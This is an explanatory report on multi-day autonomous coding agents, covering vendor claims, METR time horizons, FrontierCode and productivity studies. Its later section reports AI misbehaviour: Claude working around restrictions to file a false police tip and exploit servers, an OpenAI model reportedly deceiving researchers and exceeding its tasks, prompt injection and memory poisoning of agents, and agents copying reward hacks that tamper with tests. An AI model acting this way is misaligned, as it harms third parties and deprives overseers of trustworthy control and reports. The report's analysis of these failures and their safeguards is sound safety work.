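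At a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Yang gave a similar account of engineers' work. His team built the advertising product in ChatGPT with Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The work took six weeks, according to the talk's title. The engineers managed the agents, set up several layers of tests, and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang also warned that agents can write sloppy code and take unsafe actions, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

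Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub until August 2025, expects the code itself to matter less. The software company Taktile quotes him on its engineering blog as saying that work is moving to "a much higher abstraction", made up of specifications, reasoning and intended outcomes. He has since founded a company, Entire, on this idea.

**Fewer engineers do the same work.** Companies that sell coding agents have a reason not to advertise this, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. According to Buteau's notes, Cognition closed its internal tools team and gave the work to Devins, which freed its engineers for other tasks. Citigroup's chief executive said in October that the bank had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year by bringing work in-house, with Devin's help. In that case, the people who lose work may be contractors at other firms, who aren't included in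 the bank's headcount.

Cognition can employ more engineers while Citigroup's suppliers employ fewer. Cognition is growing very fast, so it would probably be hiring regardless of how its product affected the profession.

**Nobody is needed for days at a time.** Bessemer Venture Partners' *Devin's next commit* goes further than Wu, asking what people will build when software reaches "L5 autonomy", the equivalent of a car that can drive anywhere. Bessemer has invested in Cognition and would profit if customers believed this claim. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, told Platformer about building a "self-driving company" where some engineers look at code only when it is about to go live, which still leaves an engineer at the end of the process.

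*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a scale by the programmer Dan Shapiro that runs from "spicy autocomplete" at Level 0 to the "dark factory", a term for a plant that needs no lights because it runs without workers. In a 2026 conference talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Zakariasson put most users at Levels 2 and 3, where people still work back and forth with the agent or review what it writes. Zakariasson worked mostly at Level 4, checking the results first and the code only if necessary.

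Cursor has the best evidence for unattended work over several days. Besides Lin's week-long run, Cursor reported that hundreds of agents can make real progress on one codebase for weeks. It also said that coordination was still difficult, some agents ran far too long, and agents needed periodic restarts because they drifted. These were research projects with no customers. Lin's system let small errors through to keep up its speed, which a bank could not allow in its payment software without a final check before release.

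Experience at the payments company Block raises a different doubt. Jones (2026) explains in *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* that the company's 3,500 engineers were already using AI heavily, but customers were not getting new features any faster. Jones does not argue against agents, but Block had to prepare its repositories for them, automate more of the review and give them information from across the company. If writing the code was never the slowest step, an agent that writes it overnight may just lengthen the queue for the next step.

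### Devin's record since 2024

Cognition also promised a great deal in March 2024, when Wu introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer", with videos of it repairing bugs, building a website and completing paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from public software projects, Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the test. The best earlier system that wasn't told which files to edit had resolved 1.96%.

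The result was a big advance, but Devin still failed about six times out of seven. The videos showed successes, so viewers could easily have thought it succeeded more often.

According to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese history of the company, Devin's demonstrations spread widely, but early users ran into frequent failures and unpredictable results, and sometimes spent more time reviewing its work than they saved. Devin cost $500 a month at the time. In early 2025, it completed three of the 20 real tasks that the research lab Answer.AI gave it.

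Cognition then made more modest claims. According to Huxiu, it began to present Devin as a way to get through tedious work that programmers put off, and it bought what remained of Windsurf, whose editor keeps a programmer in control. By June 2025, Wu (2025) was saying in *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* that Devin's first widely useful job was repetitive migrations, such as moving thousands of files to a newer version of a programming language, followed by fixing small bugs and then larger ones. In one example he gave, a person closely follows 10% to 20% of a task and leaves the rest to Devin.

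Devin has changed too much since the 2025 test for the results to describe it now. Its share of the changes to Cognition's own code rose from 16% to 80% in early 2026, according to Buteau's notes, and Cognition put it at 89% in May. Cognition's engineers know Devin better than any customer does and have a strong incentive to use it, but they also have to maintain the code it writes.

In the June 2025 talk, Wu predicted that agents would take on whole projects next, and Cognition launched Bots to do that 17 months later. He also predicted that coding agents' capacity for work would grow by 16 to 64 times (four to six doublings) within a year. "Capacity for work" has no agreed unit, so nobody can say exactly whether this came true, though METR's time horizons measure something similar. Wu's record suggests that he is often right about what agents will do next, but in 2024 he called Devin a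 software engineer well before it could do the job.

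## What the evidence says about multi-day software work

Cognition advertises "4.5x more PRs per message" as a measure of what its agents can do. The figure divides the number of pull requests (PRs) by the number of messages people sent to get them, so it can rise even when the number of PRs falls. For example, if an engineer gets ten PRs from ten messages one week and nine PRs from two messages the next, the ratio rises from 1 to 4.5.

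The ratio of PRs to messages shows how much an agent gets done before it needs another instruction, and someone who gets nine PRs for two messages has more time for other things. But a Bot that starts work on a schedule needs hardly any messages, so it would have a high ratio even if it opened only one trivial PR every morning.

### Counting pull requests

One engineer reported 1,900 PRs a week. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only reading them would have about 76 seconds for each, which is enough to check a spelling correction but not a new payment page.

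Other people or other agents must therefore be reading most of those PRs, or nobody is. If an agent makes the same small update in hundreds of repositories, an engineer can reasonably approve the method, read a few examples and rely on tests for the rest. That approach would be reckless for hundreds of unrelated changes to a bank's software, and the number of PRs alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

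Most people who use Devin produce far fewer PRs than the engineer with 1,900 a week, at least in public. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents on GitHub, found that 1,220 people had opened the 12,600 Devin PRs it sampled most recently, or about ten each. The sample isn't random and leaves out the private repositories where companies do most of their work.

Amplifying also found that 70.4% of Devin's public PRs get merged. This is a better measure than a count of PRs opened, since somebody had to accept each merged change. But the rate also depends on which tasks people give Devin. A team that gives it only easy jobs will merge a larger share of its work than a team that tries it on everything.

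### What Citigroup's figures cover

The largest customer result Cognition can cite is from Citigroup, which has 14,000 engineers using Devin and a 30% cut in vendor spending. According to Shao, the bank's chief executive gave both figures on October 13, five weeks before Cognition launched Bots, so they don't show whether an agent can run a project for weeks.

They also don't show how much Citigroup saved overall. If a bank cuts its vendor spending from $100 million to $70 million but spends $20 million more on its own engineers and on Devin, its vendor spending falls by 30% but the work costs only 10% less. Citigroup may have saved more or less than this. The number of users is even less informative, because an engineer who opens Devin once a month counts the same as one who uses it all day.

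### How METR measures a 27-hour task

Independent tests avoid some of these problems, because the tester chooses the tasks and knows what a correct result looks like. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

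METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, then giving the model the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its established set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria that a program can check. The set has too few long tasks to give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so METR needed harder tasks to test the latest models.

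Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The horizon is therefore the length of task that the model completes half the time.

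A horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour working days of a skilled person's time. The model may finish the same work much sooner. But it can't necessarily do everything an engineer does in three and a half days, because an engineer also deals with meetings, interruptions and vague requests.

A 50% success rate is also low for unsupervised work. If b = 1, a value chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

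METR can't reliably measure the 99% horizon. METR (2026) explained in a January note that even a few broken or unfair tasks could keep every model from scoring above 98%. The calculated 99% horizon would then be zero for all of them, however good they were.

Low reliability matters less when failure is easy to detect. If the tests caught every bad attempt and a second attempt were as likely to work as the first, at least one of two tries at a 27-hour task would succeed 75% of the time. But a model that misunderstood a task once will often misunderstand it again. Retrying also fails if the agent cheats on the tests.

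Cognition claims that a Bot can manage a project for days or weeks, but METR's time horizon doesn't measure how well an agent manages other agents. A Bot might divide a four-week project of 160 hours into 40 four-hour tasks for Devin agents. Each task would be well within METR's figure. The Bot would also have to divide the project sensibly, notice when two pieces don't fit together and remember why the team changed its mind.

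### When would the horizon reach a month of work?

If the trend held, the horizon would reach 54 hours after 3.6 months and 108 hours after 7.2. The time needed to reach 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, is

3.6 × log₂(160/27) ≈ 9.2 months

which from November 20, 2026 means late August 2027. The model would still fail half of such tasks. With the same simple curve as before, reaching 80% success on 160-hour tasks would take two more doublings, until the spring of 2028.

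Small errors in the doubling time barely change the date when the horizon would reach 160 hours. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. At that pace, the horizon would reach 160 hours in a little over ten months.

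The starting point is less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to test what would happen if the human completion times were wrong. METR normally takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. But few people attempted some of the tasks, and METR had to estimate the times for others because nobody succeeded at them.

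The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. An error the size of the usual difference between two people could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. For the newest result, that means the horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and could reach 160 hours in five to nearly 14 months.

Some corrections raise the models' time horizons. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some skilled people fail is harder than the times of successful attempts alone suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, METR's times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer's, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

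Each doubling may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily, which gives the forecast some support. But going from 27 hours to 160 is a sixfold increase into a range where there has been little to measure, and it could be easier or harder than the previous sixfold increase.

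Longer tasks are also likely to involve a different kind of work. METR pointed out in January that all its tasks were self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require working with others. It wasn't sure what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a model can replace a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone.

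### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update included some tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the result.

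Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that on coding and optimization they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. Training probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. A program can quickly check whether code passes a test, but finding out whether a company chose the right feature to build may take a year.

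Software projects involve both kinds of work. An agent building the birdwatching app can test whether the photo button opens the camera, but not whether Android users would prefer the old map. The longer a project lasts, the more decisions come up that the agent can't test, so a forecast based on checkable tasks will probably be too optimistic about whole projects.

### Real tasks inside the AI labs

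Model developers also have data on how agents do in everyday work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's figures two months later were more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, the long computing jobs that produce new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model.

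The September announcement and the 46% figure can both be right, because the announcement was about well-defined tasks that a person directs, while the 46% is for agents working alone. Working alone is closer to what a persistent agent does overnight. The best models METR tested succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of about three hours. That is a roughly tenfold difference in task length, though AI research isn't the same as ordinary software work and the models may differ.

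The 79% figure is encouraging for the standing jobs Cognition describes, such as watching a service's response times. An agent that watches a system has a clear standard to compare it with, and a person can often confirm a problem quickly. An agent writing new code for the core of a complicated system can go wrong in more ways.

Cost could also limit how many agents a company runs. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An AI lab may consider that good value, but a company that wants a Bot to maintain its Android app would not, although it would also need far less computing.

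In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this kind of data shows the popular forecasts are badly mistaken. Naam compared the internal results from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart, using the stricter standard of 80% success. For September 1, one estimate put the horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

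If agents can be trusted with only 12 minutes of real work, it is hard to see how they could run a project for weeks. Part of the gap between that figure and the forecast for agents comes from the forecast rather than METR's tests. Forecasters got 26.7 hours at 80% success by extending METR's chart using ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In November, METR itself measured up to 27 hours, but at only 50% success, which is much easier to reach. The forecast therefore seems to have been higher than METR's own measurements supported.

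Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that some internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. METR's broken tasks cause the same problem for its 99% horizon, and a better model would barely improve either figure.

These objections don't undermine Naam's main point that real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks and that agents do worse on them. For a company deciding what to delegate, OpenAI's 46% is probably a better guide than METR's 27 hours, at least until the company has its own records.

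Anthropic has published less. Newsroom America mentions an early November METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR released the study with heavy redactions, and Naam writes that Anthropic forced METR to remove the most compelling evidence. Outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's agents with OpenAI's on everyday work.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

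Benchmarks can test some of what makes real work harder. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code, so a benchmark should test whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Cognition published the first version of FrontierCode in June and a harder one in October.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 132 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote them for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The tasks leave some things unstated, as a colleague's request would. An agent is expected to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that would catch a real bug.

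Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent has to write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions list which features to leave out, explain how to treat unusual inputs and require the new version to be 5,000 times faster, so an agent that follows them carefully has little left to guess.

A FrontierCode task might instead describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. In the gym's app, for example, customers who cancel a class might not get a refund, and the same fault could affect personal training sessions, which the bug report doesn't mention. An agent that fixes only class bookings would resolve the reported bug, but a good engineer would also have checked personal training sessions.

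Each task has blocking criteria, and a solution that fails any of them gets zero. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. Since no solution can score more than 100% and blocked ones score zero, at least 49.1% of its solutions must have passed the blocking criteria, and the real share is probably somewhat higher. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes.

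Cognition's own results from October cover several models that the three products use or have used.

| Model | Connection to the products | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Runs Duet | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ran Dots at launch | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Available in Devin | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition's own model | 50.0% | 23.9% |

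The scores are for models, not finished products, so they don't show whether Duet would beat a Bot. A Bot can also use the strongest models from other labs.

They do show that larger changes are much harder for some models than for others. The model solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1. SWE-2 was less than five points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 but is almost 22 points behind on 2.0. This matters for Wu's plan to save money by giving routine code to cheaper models, because the Bot has to recognize which work is routine, and a task that looks small may turn out to affect ten other files.

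Cognition had reason to prefer the older test, FrontierCode 1.1. Its September announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), promoted the model as within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on that test and 64% cheaper. The Terminal-Bench 4 results in the same announcement were a warning sign, with SWE-2 scoring 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scoring 55.8%.

The scores Cognition published on October 13 also can't be ranked together with those in its comparison two weeks later. Cognition first reported a score of 60.5% for Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode 1.1, then 47.5% for the same model in the later comparison. The lower figure probably comes from a harder selection of tasks called "Main", since SWE-2's score in that comparison matches its Main score from September.

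Cognition writes and runs the benchmark and uses it to advertise models, so it has an interest in the results. It also benefits if the test shows that models alone aren't enough, because it sells the product around them. But its own model does badly on the test it published, and it wrote that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved", a problem that a company selling coding agents gains little by exaggerating.

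The standard may be stricter than the one most projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the solution Cognition treats as correct differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found faults in the original. Some human programmers' accepted work might therefore fail the test. This could partly explain why GitHub users merge 70.4% of Devin's PRs while the best model scores below 50%. The tasks people choose for Devin are probably also easier than those in the test.

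### More code, but how much more software?

Even a PR worth merging may not improve a product or get it to customers sooner. Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens after companies and programmers start using AI to write more code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the company later reverted did not rise.

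This is encouraging, since careless work would normally lead to a higher share of PRs being reverted. But the number of reversals would still have doubled along with the number of PRs. A team that used to merge 100 PRs a month and revert two would now merge 200 and revert four, and somebody has to handle the extra two. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how much of the code works but is hard to maintain.

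The company's order makes the result harder to interpret, because developers who know their employer is counting PRs can split one change into two. Splitting may account for some of the increase, and a doubling that exactly meets the target is a reason to be suspicious. Still, the study shows that a large group of ordinary developers, not only enthusiasts, can produce many more PRs without an obvious collapse in quality.

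Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work could have made each release bigger or more reliable, but if users had found those releases much more valuable, downloads would probably have risen too. Some of the code may also have gone into features that few people wanted.

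Another likely explanation is that the steps after coding didn't speed up. Suppose a feature takes five days to write, five to review and test, and ten to approve and release. If agents write the code five times as fast, in one day, customers get the feature after 16 days instead of 20, which is only 20% sooner. The payments company Block had a similar problem.

A persistent agent could help with some of those other steps. A Bot can test a change overnight, answer a reviewer's question immediately and remind somebody about a decision that is holding up a release. Neither study tested whether this works. If it does, Bots should increase the number of releases more than the number of PRs. Cognition could show this by publishing how long its customers' projects take from first request to release.

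### Eighteen changes in a row

The benchmarks above score an agent on a single task. A Bot that maintains an app has to change the same code repeatedly, and an early mistake can make all the later changes harder.

Suppose the agent updating the birdwatching app has a 95% chance of getting each of its 18 changes right, and that getting one right or wrong doesn't affect the others. The chance that all 18 are right is 0.95^18, or about 40%. If the chance for each change is 99%, the chance for all 18 is about 83%. So an agent that does very well on single tasks can still leave a fault somewhere in a six-week project.

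A reviewer who catches mistakes improves these odds, because the agent can fix a faulty change before building on it. If nobody catches them, the odds are probably worse than calculated. An agent that misunderstands in week one how the app stores sightings may repeat the mistake in week two and then preserve it in its notes.

Neither Haga's account of a Bot's first days nor Cursor's week-long experiment covers enough time to settle this. A fair test would be to give an agent and a team of engineers the same app to work on for two months, change some of the requirements halfway through, and then ask new engineers to add a feature to each version. The time the new engineers needed would show how well the agent and the team had each maintained the code.

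## What can go wrong when agents work unattended

A mistake in a pull request usually does no harm until somebody merges it. But an agent with a browser, an inbox and logins can also make mistakes that take effect immediately, and if it works at night, its owner may not find out until much later.

### Working around a restriction

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carried them out, and the form was on one of those pages.

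Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would have understood that a false murder tip was off limits too, but any list of forbidden actions has gaps. An agent that works for months will come across more of these gaps than one that does a single task.

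The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic published several such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

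Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This is awkward for companies that sell persistent agents, because customers want something similar. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI's chief executive compared delegating work to a Dot with delegating it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". An engineer who finds another way when the first one fails is valuable, but only if they can tell a technical fault from a deliberate restriction.

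Published rates for this behavior vary widely with the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In September, Anthropic wrote about similar incidents and argued that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the serious cases, but the false murder tip came from a harmless assignment.

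At the other extreme, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). Even that rate can add up. If a Bot ran ten Devins and each produced 500 completions a day, the team would produce 10,000 every two days. At exactly 0.01%, one of those would get around a restriction. Most such cases would probably be trivial, and the real rate could be much lower.

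Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this behavior less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for test environments that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert matters because nobody at the Philadelphia police knew there was anything to look for.

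Customers can't turn off the internet for an agent that needs it, but they can restrict its access. Cognition's network controls would stop a Bot from submitting a form to the police if the administrator had allowed only the company's own services. Dots and Duet need to reach more of the web. OpenAI's fixed rules for purchases and logins wouldn't apply to a public form that requires neither, so its separate check on a Dot's actions would have to catch the problem. Duet asks before sending messages, which should include submitting a form like this one, though Anthropic's examples don't make that clear.

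### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI found related problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, which seemed well suited to Dots because it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, it didn't follow instructions, acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI therefore launched Dots on the existing model.

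Deception would be especially harmful in a persistent agent because an owner who was asleep while it worked has to rely on a record of what it did. If the model writes that record, a deceptive model can leave out anything it should not have done. A log that the harness keeps automatically is safer.

TechSpot said OpenAI had delayed the launch it planned for October, while Gangwar reported that OpenAI had canceled it. Later events fit a cancellation better, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. A Dot's owner can't tell from the improvements OpenAI advertised whether that model is also better at staying within its instructions.

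OpenAI deserves some credit for holding back a stronger model just before its biggest product launch of the fall. The episode suggests that a model can get better at working alone without getting better at staying within limits, so a company using persistent agents should repeat its own checks whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the bad instruction, and a persistent agent gives outsiders many more opportunities to do so. A chatbot mostly reads what its user pastes into it, while a Dot or Duet reads an inbox that anyone can write to. A Bot may read bug reports, error messages and code from outside projects. Much of this text arrives when nobody is supervising the agent.

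A made-up rate shows how much exposure matters. If an agent obeys one hostile message in 1,000 and receives five a week, it will receive 260 in a year. The chance that it obeys at least one is

1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23%

Somebody who pastes a single hostile document into a chatbot that year has a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which probably makes the agent look safer than it is, since an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to thousands of people.

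Memory makes the problem worse. In a July post, Willison (2026) explained that ordinary Claude chats are vulnerable to what he calls the "lethal trifecta". Claude has private data in its memories of past conversations, it can read hostile instructions online, and it can send data out through the web addresses it opens. A persistent agent's memory is likely to hold more private data, such as customers' names, unreleased plans and the reasons behind decisions. An attacker might also use an email to plant a false instruction in the agent's notes, where it could affect the agent's work long after the email was gone.

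Anthropic had tried to keep stolen information from getting out by limiting which addresses Claude's page-reading tool could open, but Willison reported that Ayush Paul found a hole in that design. The finding was about Claude's chat rather than Duet, but it shows why even "read-only" web access can do harm. Opening a page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain stolen information.

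Rates from everyday monitoring don't measure the risk from attackers well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* puts unauthorized data transfers by Claude Mythos Preview below 0.0002% of completions, or one in 500,000. That is reassuring about what the model does by itself, but attackers choose the messages most likely to work and can keep trying. Buyers would learn more from knowing how often a determined attacker succeeds against the finished product after, say, 100 attempts.

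Each product has some defense against this. Cognition offers network controls, OpenAI limits background research to read-only access, and Duet has a classifier that checks its messages for leaks. The network controls are probably the strongest of these for software work, because a coding agent usually needs only a few services. They would be hard to use with a personal assistant that has to compare prices or book travel across the web. Customers of all three products can also reduce the damage by limiting the sensitive information the agent can access. For example, the birdwatchers' Bot could update the Android app using invented sightings, without access to users' real locations.

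### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave without an attacker. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check, as the shop's agent could have done by changing the expected price in its discount test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy reward hacking from teammates, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the designs and predictions before running them.

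Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that recognized particular test inputs. If an agent couldn't complete the task properly, it was supposed to stop and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

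Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead the next to cheat too. Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw. The results below come from several experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

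| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
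| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The second row shows that agents don't need a bad example to start cheating. One sentence about how the system accepts code led many of them to cheat, even though their instructions still prohibited it. A company that tells a Bot to keep working until all the tests pass may similarly encourage it to cheat.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. One likely reason is that even rejected code shows the next agent how to pass the test.

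#### How much of this applies to a Bot?

A Bot with many Devins differs from these teams in several ways, most of them reassuring. Its agents usually work on different tasks, and most tests in a real project are correct. The cheating also carried over mainly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A Bot that starts a new Devin for each task is closer to the second case.

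Cheating also varied by model. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5, which Duet runs on, never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. About 80% of the agents in the study used GPT-5.6 Luna. The results don't directly predict how Dots or Bots would behave, because Dots now use newer OpenAI models than Vaid tested and a Bot uses models from several labs. Vaid also notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

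The main reason for concern is that a repository works much like the shared file. Once a team merges a cheat, later agents can read it as an example of accepted code. A Bot may also look at rejected work, as the kickflow Bot does every morning to avoid repeating ideas the team has turned down. This is sensible, but it could show a new agent a trick that reviewers rejected.

Cognition's automatic PR review should catch many cheats before a team merges them, but none of the three companies' published safeguards specifically stops agents from learning from a cheat that the review has caught. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agent can't see, and warning the other agents before the code is accepted. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating substantially, while a note next to an honest agent's code in the shared file made almost no difference. So if one of a Bot's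 Devins finds a faulty test, the Bot should tell the others directly instead of leaving a comment for them to find.

### Too many questions, or too few

Asking a person before each risky action would prevent many of these failures if the person always read the request. Anthropic has found that people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. If the agent updating the birdwatching app asked permission for 50 commands on each of its 18 changes, the developers would get 900 requests in six weeks, which would take five hours to review at 20 seconds each. If it asked only before merging, they could spend over 16 minutes on each change in the same five hours.

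Fewer approval requests would probably lead to better decisions about the code, but asking at the end can't undo an email the agent has already sent. It is better to let the agent read and draft freely but require approval for steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing the app or deleting users' data. All three products allow something like this, although a Bot's rules depend largely on the customer.

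A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since a good agent mostly asks for reasonable things. A company could check by occasionally planting a request that should be refused, such as one to delete the user database, much as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons. If an engineer approves it, requiring more approvals won't help.

The companies mainly respond by reducing the number of questions. OpenAI lets owners set Custom Rules for their Dots, and a Bot collects questions in its Inbox with a recommendation for each. At kickflow, the engineer accepted the Bot's first two recommendations. That is reasonable for two questions, but someone with 30 would be tempted to accept every recommendation without reading it.

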